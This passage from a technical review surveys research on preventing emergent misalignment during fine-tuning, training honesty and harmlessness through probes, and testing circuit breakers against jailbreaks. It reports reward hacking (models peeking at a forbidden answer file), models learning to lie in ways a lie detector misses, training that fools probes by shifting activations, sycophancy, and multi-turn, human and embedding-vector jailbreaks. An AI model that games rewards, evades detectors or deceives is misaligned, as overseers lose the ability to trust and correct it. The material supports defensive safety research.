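Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, try to stop a model fine-tuned on even openly bad advice in one domain from giving bad advice in others. They leave the unwanted features in the activations and add a penalty only when fine-tuning strengthens them. Their main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and an SAE at layer 20.

The first task is to choose a few latents out of tens of thousands. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tune one copy of the model on wrong financial advice until it becomes broadly misaligned. They then compare it with the original on 44 general prompts in three stages:

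1. **Find what changed.** For each latent, compute its average activation in the misaligned model minus its average in the original. Keep the 250 largest increases and the 250 largest decreases.
2. **Test what causes misalignment.** Steer the original model along each latent's direction to see whether it becomes misaligned, and steer the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether it recovers. Keep the 40 best latents from each group.
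3. **Compare them fairly.** Steer with each remaining latent at many strengths, and find the strongest setting that makes no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Rank the latents by how much misalignment they cause and repair at that setting, and keep the top 20.

The second stage matters because many features change during fine-tuning without causing misalignment. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose latents using only the first stage or at random, the penalty reduced misalignment only partly or not at all.

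The actual fine-tuning starts again from the original model. Let $z_k$ be the activation of latent $k$ in the model in training, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ its activation in a frozen copy of the original on the same text. The penalty, averaged over the tokens of the answer, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \sum_{k \in K^+} \text{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \text{ReLU}\big(z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k\big)^2$$

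Here $K^+$ contains the latents that rose with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fell. The total loss is the ordinary training loss plus $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$. Suppose a latent in $K^+$ has an activation of 0.5 in the original model. If training raises it to 0.9, the penalty is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If training lowers it to 0.3, there is no penalty. The model can keep using the feature as much as before, which a projection would prevent.

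After one pass through the financial data, the unprotected model gave misaligned answers to 40% of new general questions. With $\lambda$ at 1,000, the rate was 21%. At 100,000 it was 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above the SAE worked better, cutting misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any extra incoherence. Those layers come after the penalty and could otherwise learn to work around it.

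Ustaomeroglu and Qu then used the same 20 latents to protect the model during fine-tuning on data from six domains, including bad legal and career advice and code with vulnerabilities. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and success at the narrow task fell by 4.14% of its original value. A developer may therefore need to find the latents only once for each model, which would remove much of the preparation work.

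The small loss on the narrow task is also the best evidence that a model can give bad advice in one domain without becoming misaligned in general. This result came from a penalty at a single layer, whereas Nadaf deleted a whole subspace at three layers, so Nadaf's projection may have removed more than necessary. However, the test set had only 29 general prompts, and misalignment gradually returned with more passes over the training data.

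### Removing the correlation instead of the concept

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to projecting concepts out of activations because the original model may use them for legitimate parts of the task. They would rather leave the concept alone and stop fine-tuning from making the model depend on it more. Their method, GRASP, does this in the weights and needs nobody to name the concept:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA.
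2. For each weight matrix, find the strongest component of the change, which has the form $u v^{\top}$. The vector $v$ describes which inputs the component responds to, and $u$ describes what it writes to the output.
3. Discard this model and fine-tune again from the start. At every step, remove that component from the gradient $G$:

$$G' = G - (u^{\top} G\, v)\, u v^{\top}$$

For a matrix with two rows and two columns, let $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. Then $uv^{\top}$ has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. If the gradient has rows (3, 5) and (2, 4), the projection changes them to (3, 0) and (2, 4), so training can still change three of the four weights.

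The method assumes that the strongest component of the change is the unwanted persona and not the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a persona pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a complex task splits into many different parts. They prove that the match between the component and the persona, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

$$1 - \frac{2m}{a\sqrt{r}} - \text{sampling noise}$$

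where $a$ is the strength of the persona's signal, $m$ is the strength of the task's, and $r$ is the number of parts the task has. If the persona's signal is ten times as strong as the task's and the task has 16 equal parts, the middle term is $2/(10 \times 4) = 0.05$. For a simple task or a weak persona, the result guarantees nothing, and the method could delete part of the task.

On a 32-billion-parameter coding model, GRASP removed all the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 98% of the gain on the task. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. It also more than halved a rightward political drift in a model trained on financial advice from Reddit.

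Nadaf also tried projecting gradients, but misalignment barely changed (26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it), and the model learned its narrow task about as well. This result is compatible with GRASP's because the two used different directions. Nadaf used persona directions found in the activations, and reports that these barely overlap with the weight changes that produce misalignment, while GRASP takes its directions from the weight changes themselves. Nadaf's comparison of gradient and activation interventions is also inexact, since the gradient experiments trained two kinds of weight matrix and the activation experiments trained seven.

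Nadaf's last training-time experiment used a method closer to GRASP's. It prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along directions shared by several models that had already become misaligned. This made misaligned answers somewhat less likely relative to aligned ones, but the rate of answers judged misaligned fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and the model became much worse at portraying a bad adviser on request. Taking the directions from weights therefore doesn't guarantee success. GRASP's better results may depend on using directions from the same training data, or on the models and tasks tested.

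### Defences that don't need a concept direction

A provider can also change the training data, the prompt or the overall loss without looking for a concept. Kaczér and colleagues compared several such defences with preventative steering:

- **A KL penalty** keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to the original model's.
- **An activation-distance penalty** keeps all activations close to the original ones, without singling out a concept.
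- **An inoculation prompt** tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant. The prompt accounts for the bad examples, so the model has less reason to become evil by default. The provider leaves the prompt out afterwards.
- **Safe data** are ordinary, harmless conversations mixed into the customer's examples, here amounting to 5% extra.

They also devised a way of choosing the safe data. For each conversation, they measured the prediction loss of the original model and of several models they had deliberately misaligned on other datasets. The score is

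$$s = \frac{L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{original}} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. If the losses are 3.0 and 1.5, the score is about 1. If they are 1.6 and 1.5, it is about 0.07. The high-scoring conversations are those that a misaligned model finds especially hard to predict, so training on them counteracts misalignment most. Many of these were refusals, which made the model's other answers less coherent, so the researchers filtered refusals out.

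The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the four datasets. The last column shows how well the model learned the bad behaviour in its training data.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Incoherent answers to unrelated questions | Misaligned answers in the training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Activation-distance penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
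| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random safe data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected safe data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Preventative steering and selected safe data prevented misalignment about equally well. Steering gave more coherent answers, while safe data let the model learn the narrow task fully. The activation-distance penalty made no difference at the strength tested, which suggests that intervening on activations helps little unless the method targets the right part of them.

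The KL penalty also prevented the model from learning one harmless task. In this dataset, the meanings of arithmetic symbols were swapped, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on the swapped problems, but fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached at most 1%, because the task required predictions unlike the original model's. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

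Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from answers it writes itself. Ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector added, final accuracy was 66.0% at low strength and 38.3% at high strength. The vector probably worsens the answers the model learns from. Accuracy reached 91.3% with 5% safe data and 91.0% with the inoculation prompt.

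Inoculation works better on larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, Drake and Eberstadt used a prompt that presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero, though the share of cases in which the model wrote insecure code also fell, from 28% to about 10%. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises a finding by Dubiński and colleagues that low rates of misalignment on general questions can be misleading for both inoculation and mixed-in data, because misalignment may still appear on prompts that resemble the training data.

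Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with a KL penalty, inoculation, preventative steering, and steering after training. Across the six domains, BLOCK-EM prevented more misalignment than any of these methods at the same level of success on the narrow task. Their comparison left out selected safe data, which did best overall in Kaczér and colleagues' study. Kaczér and colleagues, in turn, tested neither BLOCK-EM nor concept ablation, so the strongest methods from the two studies haven't been compared directly. Selected safe data have a practical advantage, because a provider can use them without an SAE or access to activations.

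### Stopping early

The simplest alternative is to stop training sooner. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every few steps during fine-tuning on insecure code, then looked for the last checkpoint at which each model was not significantly less aligned than one trained on secure code. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the task on average by that checkpoint. Five had learned at least 90%, and the other two had learned 75% and 87%.

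A difference too small to be statistically significant may still be real, so some of these checkpoints could be slightly misaligned. The approach also requires the provider to test each checkpoint. If a fine-tuning service doesn't offer checkpoints, a customer can lower the learning rate instead. On GPT-4o, training at 3% of the default rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

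Early stopping failed for models trained on reckless medical advice. Their alignment worsened early in training, and none could keep 90% of the task performance while avoiding the decline. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between the task and the test, since advice that endangers patients is itself misaligned behaviour. But BLOCK-EM preserved most of the narrow-task performance when the training data was bad advice, so penalising chosen features may be most useful for data on which early stopping fails.

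## Can honesty and harmlessness be trained through internal signals?

Besides defending against emergent misalignment, developers can use activations to train wanted traits into a model. Honesty is an obvious candidate, because a model's activations can differ between true and false answers that read alike. The risk is that training improves the score computed from the activations without improving the model's behaviour.

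### Matching activations shifted towards honesty

An early attempt was LoRRA, the 2023 method that builds the effect of steering into the weights. To make Llama-2 chat models more honest, Zou and colleagues used the opposed prompts "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". If $v_l$ is the resulting difference in activations at layer $l$, called the contrast vector, training reduces

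$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l}\lVert r'_l - (r_l + \alpha\, v_l)\rVert_2$$

where $r_l$ is the frozen model's activation without either prompt, $r'_l$ is the adapted model's, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. Only the tokens of the response count towards the loss.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. On its hardest multiple-choice version, LoRRA raised accuracy from 31.0% to 42.3% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.9% to 47.5% on the 13-billion-parameter one. Adding the contrast vectors while the model ran gave higher accuracy (47.9% and 54.0%) but took more than three times as much computation per answer. Simply telling the model to be truthful did not help.

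Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if its statements match the facts, and honest if they match what the model believes. TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, so the argument that LoRRA improved honesty rests on another result, in which a direction read from the smaller model's activations picked the right answer 55–59% of the time. They conclude that the model often knew the truth but said something else. That is plausible, but a direction that predicts correct answers may not represent what the model believes.

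### Measuring what a decision depends on

LoRRA changes what a model's activations express. A rule about reliance is narrower, because it constrains only what the model's decision depends on, as in the example of gender and résumés. Fel and colleagues write such a rule as a constrained problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{R}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \omega(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

As before, $\mathcal{R}$ is the task loss, $\omega$ is the violation of the rule, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest violation the developer will tolerate. In practice, training minimises $\mathcal{R} + \lambda\omega$, which discourages violations but doesn't guarantee that they stay below $\varepsilon$.

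To measure reliance, Fel and colleagues split the model at one layer. The lower part computes an activation $z$, and the upper part turns it into a score $s(z)$. If $v$ is the concept's direction, with length 1, the gradient-times-input penalty is

$$\omega = \mathbb{E}\big[\nu^2\big], \qquad \nu = \big(\nabla s(z)\cdot v\big)\,\big(z\cdot v\big)$$

The first factor of $\nu$ is how quickly the score changes along the concept's direction, and the second is how much of the concept the activation contains. Suppose an applicant's activation has a component of 2 along the gender direction, and each unit raises the score by 0.5. Then $\nu$ and the penalty are both 1. If training reduces the score's sensitivity to 0.1 per unit, $\nu$ falls to 0.2 and the penalty to 0.04, although the activation contains as much information about gender as before.

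Shrinking the component from 2 to 0 would also remove the penalty, so training could stop the model from representing gender at all. A developer can discourage this by blocking gradients through the second factor.

Fel and colleagues first tried reliance penalties on an image classifier. In the training photographs, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so the classifier could predict the labels from either the bird or the background. After ordinary training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6%. Several reliance penalties raised it to between 93% and 97.7%. To find the background's direction, the researchers used 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, which provided information missing from the training photographs.

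Accuracy depended on how that direction was estimated. With the image encoder frozen, worst-case accuracy was about 90% using the difference between the two groups' average activations, compared with about 80% using the direction of a trained probe. A probe is trained to separate the two groups, and the direction that best separates them may not be the one along which activations change when the concept changes.

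### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The most demanding test of the reliance penalty used a model that had learned sycophancy from apparently neutral data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that they answered correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways. OLMo-3-7B, an open model, switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

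In about half of the preference pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training with the labels reversed produced 0.6%. DPO trains a model on the differences between preferred and rejected answers, which here apparently included a tendency to give in to users that was not visible in any single pair. Only 11 of some 260,000 pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and the model did not abandon a right answer in any of those 11.

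Developers have little sycophancy to filter out of the preference data. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that a probe had linked to sycophancy, but this had weak effects. Fel and colleagues had a language model judge the data, and it found sycophancy in under 1% of the pairs, more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones.

Fel and colleagues therefore kept the data unchanged and applied the gradient-times-input penalty during DPO. They used the preference margin as $s$, which measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. They took the sycophancy direction from the pre-DPO model. The penalty kept sycophancy close to its earlier level, while average performance on six benchmarks stayed close to that of the ordinary DPO model.

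Filtering, inoculation prompts and a penalty on individual answers reduced sycophancy only by also losing some of the benefit of DPO, much as a lower learning rate did. Preventative steering did moderately well. The gradient-times-input penalty also worked at similar strengths on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

These results make a good case for training on reliance when the fault lies in the dataset as a whole. The choice of penalty matters, though, because other reliance penalties failed in the same experiment, including one that swaps the concept's component with that of another example. The experiment also tested only one kind of sycophancy, giving in when a user disputes a fact, so reducing flattery might require a different direction.

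### Penalising a forbidden shortcut

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developer did not intend. Fel and colleagues designed a task in which cheating could help a model earn reward. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. In the prompt, they gave the model only a range for the target and told it not to open a file that contained the target. A correct answer earned the full reward on the first attempt and slightly less on later ones, whether or not the model had opened the file.

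To discourage peeking, they subtracted an expression cost from the reward:

1. Have the model solve the same puzzle 32 times.
2. Score the activations at every token along a direction for cheating, and keep the highest score from each solution.
3. Standardise the 32 scores, so that 0 is the group's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
4. Multiply each standardised score by up to 0.4 and subtract the result from the reward.

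At full strength, a solution that earned 1 by peeking and scored 2 ends up with 0.2, while an honest solution that earned 1 and scored −0.5 ends up with 1.2.

Ordinary training raised peeking from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and penalizing a random direction made no difference. Penalizing the cheating direction almost eliminated peeking, and the model solved 96–98% of puzzles without peeking. Discarding solutions that involved peeking, without any penalty, worked in only one of three runs.

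The high solve rate calls for some caution because the target was always the lowest number in the range, so a model could earn full reward by noticing this pattern. "Honest" here means only that the model didn't open the file.

A second task provides better evidence. The researchers gave the same models, with no further training, chess puzzles and a forbidden file containing the best move. The original model peeked at the file 30% of the time and solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. After ordinary training on the number puzzles, the model peeked 99% of the time. Models trained with the internal penalty peeked at most 0.4% of the time and solved 48–71% of the puzzles honestly.

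The highest chess result came from a penalty computed by a separate, frozen model that read the solutions. The other versions computed the penalty from the activations of the model being trained and reached 48–60%. The frozen model was also much larger, with 35 billion parameters, so its size may explain the better result.

### Training a model to be harmless

The simplest way to use a probe against harmful text is to label training data with it. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) generated five replies to each toxic comment with a 1-billion-parameter model. They used a probe to pick the least toxic reply as the preferred answer and the most toxic as the rejected one, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when a text classifier picked the pairs. The comparison favoured the classifier because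 it also scored the test, and toxicity is usually visible in the text anyway. The experiment shows that probe labels can reduce toxicity, but not that they work better than a text classifier's labels.

Wehner and Fritz also penalised the probe's score directly while fine-tuning on toxic comments, but this hardly helped. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 35% with the penalty and to 38% without it. They tested 100 prompts in a single run, so the difference could be due to chance.

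Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, made the direct penalty work better. They started with two chat models that comply with most harmful requests, Mistral-7B and a Llama-3-8B whose refusal direction had been deleted. At each step, the model writes answers, a probe gives every token a harmfulness score $z$, and training reduces the average of

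$$\max(0,\; 1 + z)$$

together with a KL penalty on changes to ordinary answers. A token that scores 0.5 costs 1.5, and one that scores −1 or lower costs nothing.

When Libon and colleagues used a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero but the answers stayed harmful, scoring above 0.40 on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale. The activations had crossed the probe's boundary without a matching change in behaviour. The researchers then kept training the probe on the current model's activations after each update, and harmful answers became much rarer. A set of 16 probes, any of which could flag a token, worked better than one.

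At most 1% of the trained models' replies to harmful requests were explicit refusals, because nothing in the loss trains them to refuse. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model defined a "bomb" as an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other replies were broken text, particularly those from the Mistral model. A provider that wants clear refusals would have to train for them separately.

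### Why a frozen reader worked better

Fel and colleagues repeated this experiment with a different signal. They passed each answer through a frozen copy of the original model, measured the copy's activations along a harmfulness direction, and used the result as a reward. Each token's reward also depended on the harmfulness of the tokens after it.

The table gives their results on harmful requests they had not used to choose the models, with Mistral first and Llama second. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well the probe from before training works on the trained model. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful answer above a random safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

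| Training | Harmfulness | Harmfulness after prefilling | Safe requests answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73, 0.72 | 0.77, 0.76 | 91%, 89% | 0.87, 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.38, 0.52 | 0.62, 0.42 | 91%, 90% | 0.86, 0.87 |
| Penalty from an updated probe | 0.21, 0.30 | 0.22, 0.26 | 91%, 86% | 0.64, 0.52 |
| Reward from the current model's activations | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.07, 0.03 | 72%, 73% | 0.84, 0.85 |
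| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01, 0.03 | 0.02, 0.03 | 67%, 81% | 0.84, 0.85 |

A penalty sends gradients back through the probe into the activations it reads, so training can make the same answer look harmless by changing those activations. When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the activations for a given answer never change, so the model being trained can improve its score only by writing something else. The fixed probe of Libon and colleagues lacked this advantage because it read the activations of a model that was still changing.

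Freezing the reader may matter less than blocking those gradients. A reward from the current model's activations reduced harmfulness about as much as one from the frozen copy, and the original probe still worked about as well. When Fel and colleagues added a direct penalty to training with a frozen reader, the original probe's score dropped by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. The concept's encoding had changed, but a newly trained probe could still find it.

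The comparison probably makes the rewards look somewhat better than they are. Fel and colleagues tried many combinations of reward strength, number of samples and discounting for their own method, but for the probe penalty they varied only its strength, and they ran each setting once. The rewards also measured only harmfulness, so they did not encourage useful answers. They made the models refuse more harmless requests, and with longer training the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals.

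### Rewards for honest answers

For honesty, Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against probes for deception. They tested it on MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. This comes closer to measuring honesty than TruthfulQA does. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of probes. The model lost no general ability, and its answers stayed coherent, unlike many in the harmlessness experiment. When asked to argue that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the trained model answered that it did exist. The test had only 100 prompts, and the researchers used MASK scores to choose which version of each model to report, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

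Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Their system works in stages:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A further probe scores the retraction or correction, using activations from a frozen copy of the original model.
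4. Reinforcement learning uses this score as a reward, multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

On Gemma-3-12B, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the trained model making fewer false claims. The rest came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it. The corrections themselves accounted for 13 points, and their effect on the accuracy of the rest of the answer accounted for 35. Most of the benefit therefore requires running the probes after training.

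The 10-point improvement seems real. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 and 63.6), so it had not just become vaguer. The method's strongest advantage is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on rewards for 300 training steps, and estimate that having a large model check the claims with web searches would have cost about $344,000. They still needed that large model to label the data for the probes and used it to grade the final test, so any consistent errors it makes could affect both.

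A reward can't teach a behaviour that the model almost never shows. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by steering the model at different strengths while it generates answers during training. Each answer earns its ordinary task reward plus a bonus proportional to the steering strength, and training teaches the successful behaviour to the unsteered model. The method changed how models express confidence and helped them resist misleading context, without reducing accuracy. Because the bonus depends on the steering strength and not on a probe, the model can't learn to earn it by evading a probe. But the bonus also doesn't measure whether the answer shows the intended behaviour.

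### When a lie detector teaches evasion

A lie detector that misses too many lies can make a model more deceptive. Cundy and Gleave (2025) showed this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using 65,000 examples that each contained a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. They trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. Their simulated human labellers preferred deceptive answers unless the probe detected them, giving 2 points to an undetected lie, 1 to a truthful answer and −1 to a detected lie.

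If the detector catches a share $p$ of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns on average

$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p$$

On average, a lie earns less than the 1 point for telling the truth whenever $p$ is above one third, and at $p = 0.7$ it earns −0.1. Yet when detectors caught less than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers. The models had found the kinds of lie that the detector missed, rather than lying at random.

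A better detector was one of three things that made honesty more likely. When the detector caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive.

Giving the model less chance to explore also limited deception. DPO trains the model on fixed pairs of answers, whereas reinforcement learning lets it try many answers of its own and learn which ones get past the detector. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% for realistic detectors and rose only gradually as the detectors got worse.

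The third was a strong KL penalty, which kept the model close to its fairly honest starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening this penalty reduced deception towards zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and with the weakest penalty, the answers followed a fixed, unnatural template.

Cundy and Gleave recommend training with detectors that catch more than 90% of lies and checking the result with a separate detector kept out of training. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They expect detectors to improve with model size, but also expect larger systems to need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

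## Do these defences hold against attacks they were not trained on?

An attacker can search for whatever a defence misses, just as a model in training can learn to lie in ways that a detector misses. Developers can't train on every attack, so their defences need to work against attacks that nobody has tried yet. There are good reasons to hope they will, but those reasons rest on assumptions that later tests have cast doubt on.

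### Three arguments for generalisation

Zou and colleagues make the main argument in their case for circuit breakers. They propose to cover harmful outputs, which they consider a well-defined set, instead of the endless variety of inputs that can lead to them:

1. Countless prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but to write it the model has to pass through one of a fairly small set of harmful internal states.
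2. Training on examples of harmful text changes all the states in that set.
3. Therefore the model can't complete the harmful answer, whichever prompt the attacker uses.

The first premise holds only if a harmful answer produces similar activations in every context. The second requires training examples that represent every kind of harm the developer wants to prevent.

Another argument is that activations represent meaning more than wording, which is why Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed deeper layers. If so, training on one phrasing of a request should also protect against paraphrases and disguised versions. But this requires training to act on the harmful meaning itself rather than something that accompanies it in the examples, such as certain words or a writing style.

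The last argument is that a defence has a chance to interrupt a harmful answer at every token, so longer answers should be easier to stop. Suppose a defence had a 2% chance of stopping the model at each token, independently of the others. A 100-token answer would get through only 13% of the time, since $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$. In practice, the chances are unlikely to be independent. If something in the conversation causes the defence to miss the first token, it probably causes it to miss the rest too, and then a long answer is hardly easier to stop than a short one.

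### Transfer between kinds of harm

Zou and colleagues tested whether training against one category of harm also protects a model against others. They divided their circuit-breaker data into six categories and trained a separate model on each. They then attacked every model with requests from all six categories and averaged the results over six attacks.

Attacks rarely succeeded when the request came from the category a model had been trained on. In other categories, their success depended largely on how similar the category was to the training data. Training on a broad category, harmful and illegal activities, protected models better in other categories than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

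Circuit breakers can resist attacks they weren't trained on when their training data covered the type of harm involved, but they are less reliable against new types of harm. Developers can't collect training examples of harms that nobody has thought of. The form of the text also matters. Simko and colleagues found that circuit breakers changed activations less when harmful text was in another language or had unusual capitalization.

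### The same answer in a different conversation

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn attacks, in which the attacker sends one prompt. Crescendo is a multi-turn jailbreak that gradually builds on the model's own replies. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used Crescendo to study how Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with and without circuit breakers, represents harmful answers (*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*).

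The researchers first trained probes to distinguish activations on the circuit-breaker set from activations on the retain set. The probes correctly classified more than 99% of tokens in unseen single-turn examples. The researchers then took five Crescendo conversations that had ended in a harmful answer, kept the answer's wording fixed, and varied how much of the earlier conversation was included in the model's input.

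As the context included more of the conversation, the probes generally classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. When a direct harmful request replaced the conversation, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose again. The same harmful text can therefore produce activations that look harmful or harmless depending on what came before it, which is a problem for the first premise. This result also undermines the argument from length, because the context affected the whole answer.

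Presenting the conversation as a single prompt gave nearly identical results, so the content of the context seems to matter more than the number of turns. But the evidence is narrow, because Bullwinkel and colleagues chose five conversations in which the attack had worked. They also acknowledge that the probes may have responded to some difference other than harmfulness.

They also ran automated Crescendo attacks on ten harmful requests, with 20 attempts at each. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the one with circuit breakers, a far smaller reduction than Zou and colleagues found in single-turn tests. The effect varied widely between requests. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% for a request about Molotov cocktails but rose from 52.9% to 62.5% for one about firearms, although with so few attempts the rise could be chance.

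The training data may explain part of the weakness. Lu and colleagues got much better protection against another multi-turn attack after they added harmful multi-turn conversations to the circuit-breaker training set. But this requires the developer to anticipate the form of the attack, which circuit breakers were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Human attackers

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers, people who test models by attacking them. The red-teamers could chat with the models but had no access to weights or activations. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three people tried for at most 30 minutes each to get a harmful answer. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o judged the answer harmful.

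All the defended models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table compares the human results with the share of requests for which at least one of six automated attacks worked. DeRTa, which teaches a model to refuse at any point in its answer, is the only defence in the test that trains on outputs alone.

| Defence | Automated attacks | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
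| Cygnet | 0.0% | 70.4% |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Cygnet, which combines circuit breakers with other methods, appeared to resist automated attacks better than circuit breakers alone, but human attacks less well. However, its result against automated attacks comes from Zou and colleagues' paper and may involve a different system prompt. Circuit breakers and LAT had nearly the same results against automated attacks, but human attackers succeeded against LAT much more often.

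About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Successful attacks took only 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Some red-teamers reported that the circuit-breaker model seemed to react to particular terms and that rewording often avoided the reaction. These are only impressions, but they suggest that part of the defence depends on vocabulary, contrary to the argument from abstraction.

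The human test included no undefended model, so it doesn't show how much each defence helped. The teams also differed between defences, and the human attackers had advantages over the automated ones, such as several turns and a choice of settings. The three defences that act on activations did better than DeRTa in both tests, which is some evidence in their favour, but the automated results poorly predicted how often human attackers would succeed.

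Public contests can recruit many more attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which more than 500 participants tested defences against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. These results support human testing in general, but they aren't direct evidence about circuit breakers or LAT, which the contest didn't include.

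### A stronger attack on the input vectors

In tests of circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues reported that the input embedding attack, which optimises vectors in place of words, succeeded only 15.7% of the time on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these low rates suspicious because, in other areas of machine learning, an attacker who can change the input vectors without limit should always succeed. A low rate can therefore mean that the attack was weak.

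They changed how the attack updates the vectors and where it starts, which raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. They then sampled 20 answers during each attack and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. Both rates rose to 100%, and their changes required no tuning.

The last step made success easier to achieve as well as to find, but a real attacker can also keep the best of 20 answers. A more serious concern is that Schwinn and Geisler used HarmBench's classifier, which Simko and colleagues later found to count embedding attacks as successful far more often than StrongREJECT does. However, Schwinn and Geisler checked a random sample of 20 answers by hand and found only one that the classifier had wrongly counted as harmful. Their figure may be too high, but the original claim of strong resistance to this attack doesn't hold.

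The same attack also succeeded every time on Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B and an ordinary Mistral-7B, so the weakness is not specific to circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler add that the threat matters mainly for open-weight models, because users of a hosted model can send only text. Someone with the weights could also fine-tune the model, and circuit breakers offer little protection against that.

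### Adapting the attack to the defence

Tests differ in how far the attacker adapts to the defence. A static test reuses a fixed set of prompts that worked on earlier models. A stronger test runs a standard search, such as GCG, on the defended model. An adaptive test, which is stronger still, changes the attack to exploit the way the defence works. Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers with static and search-based attacks, but no adaptive ones.

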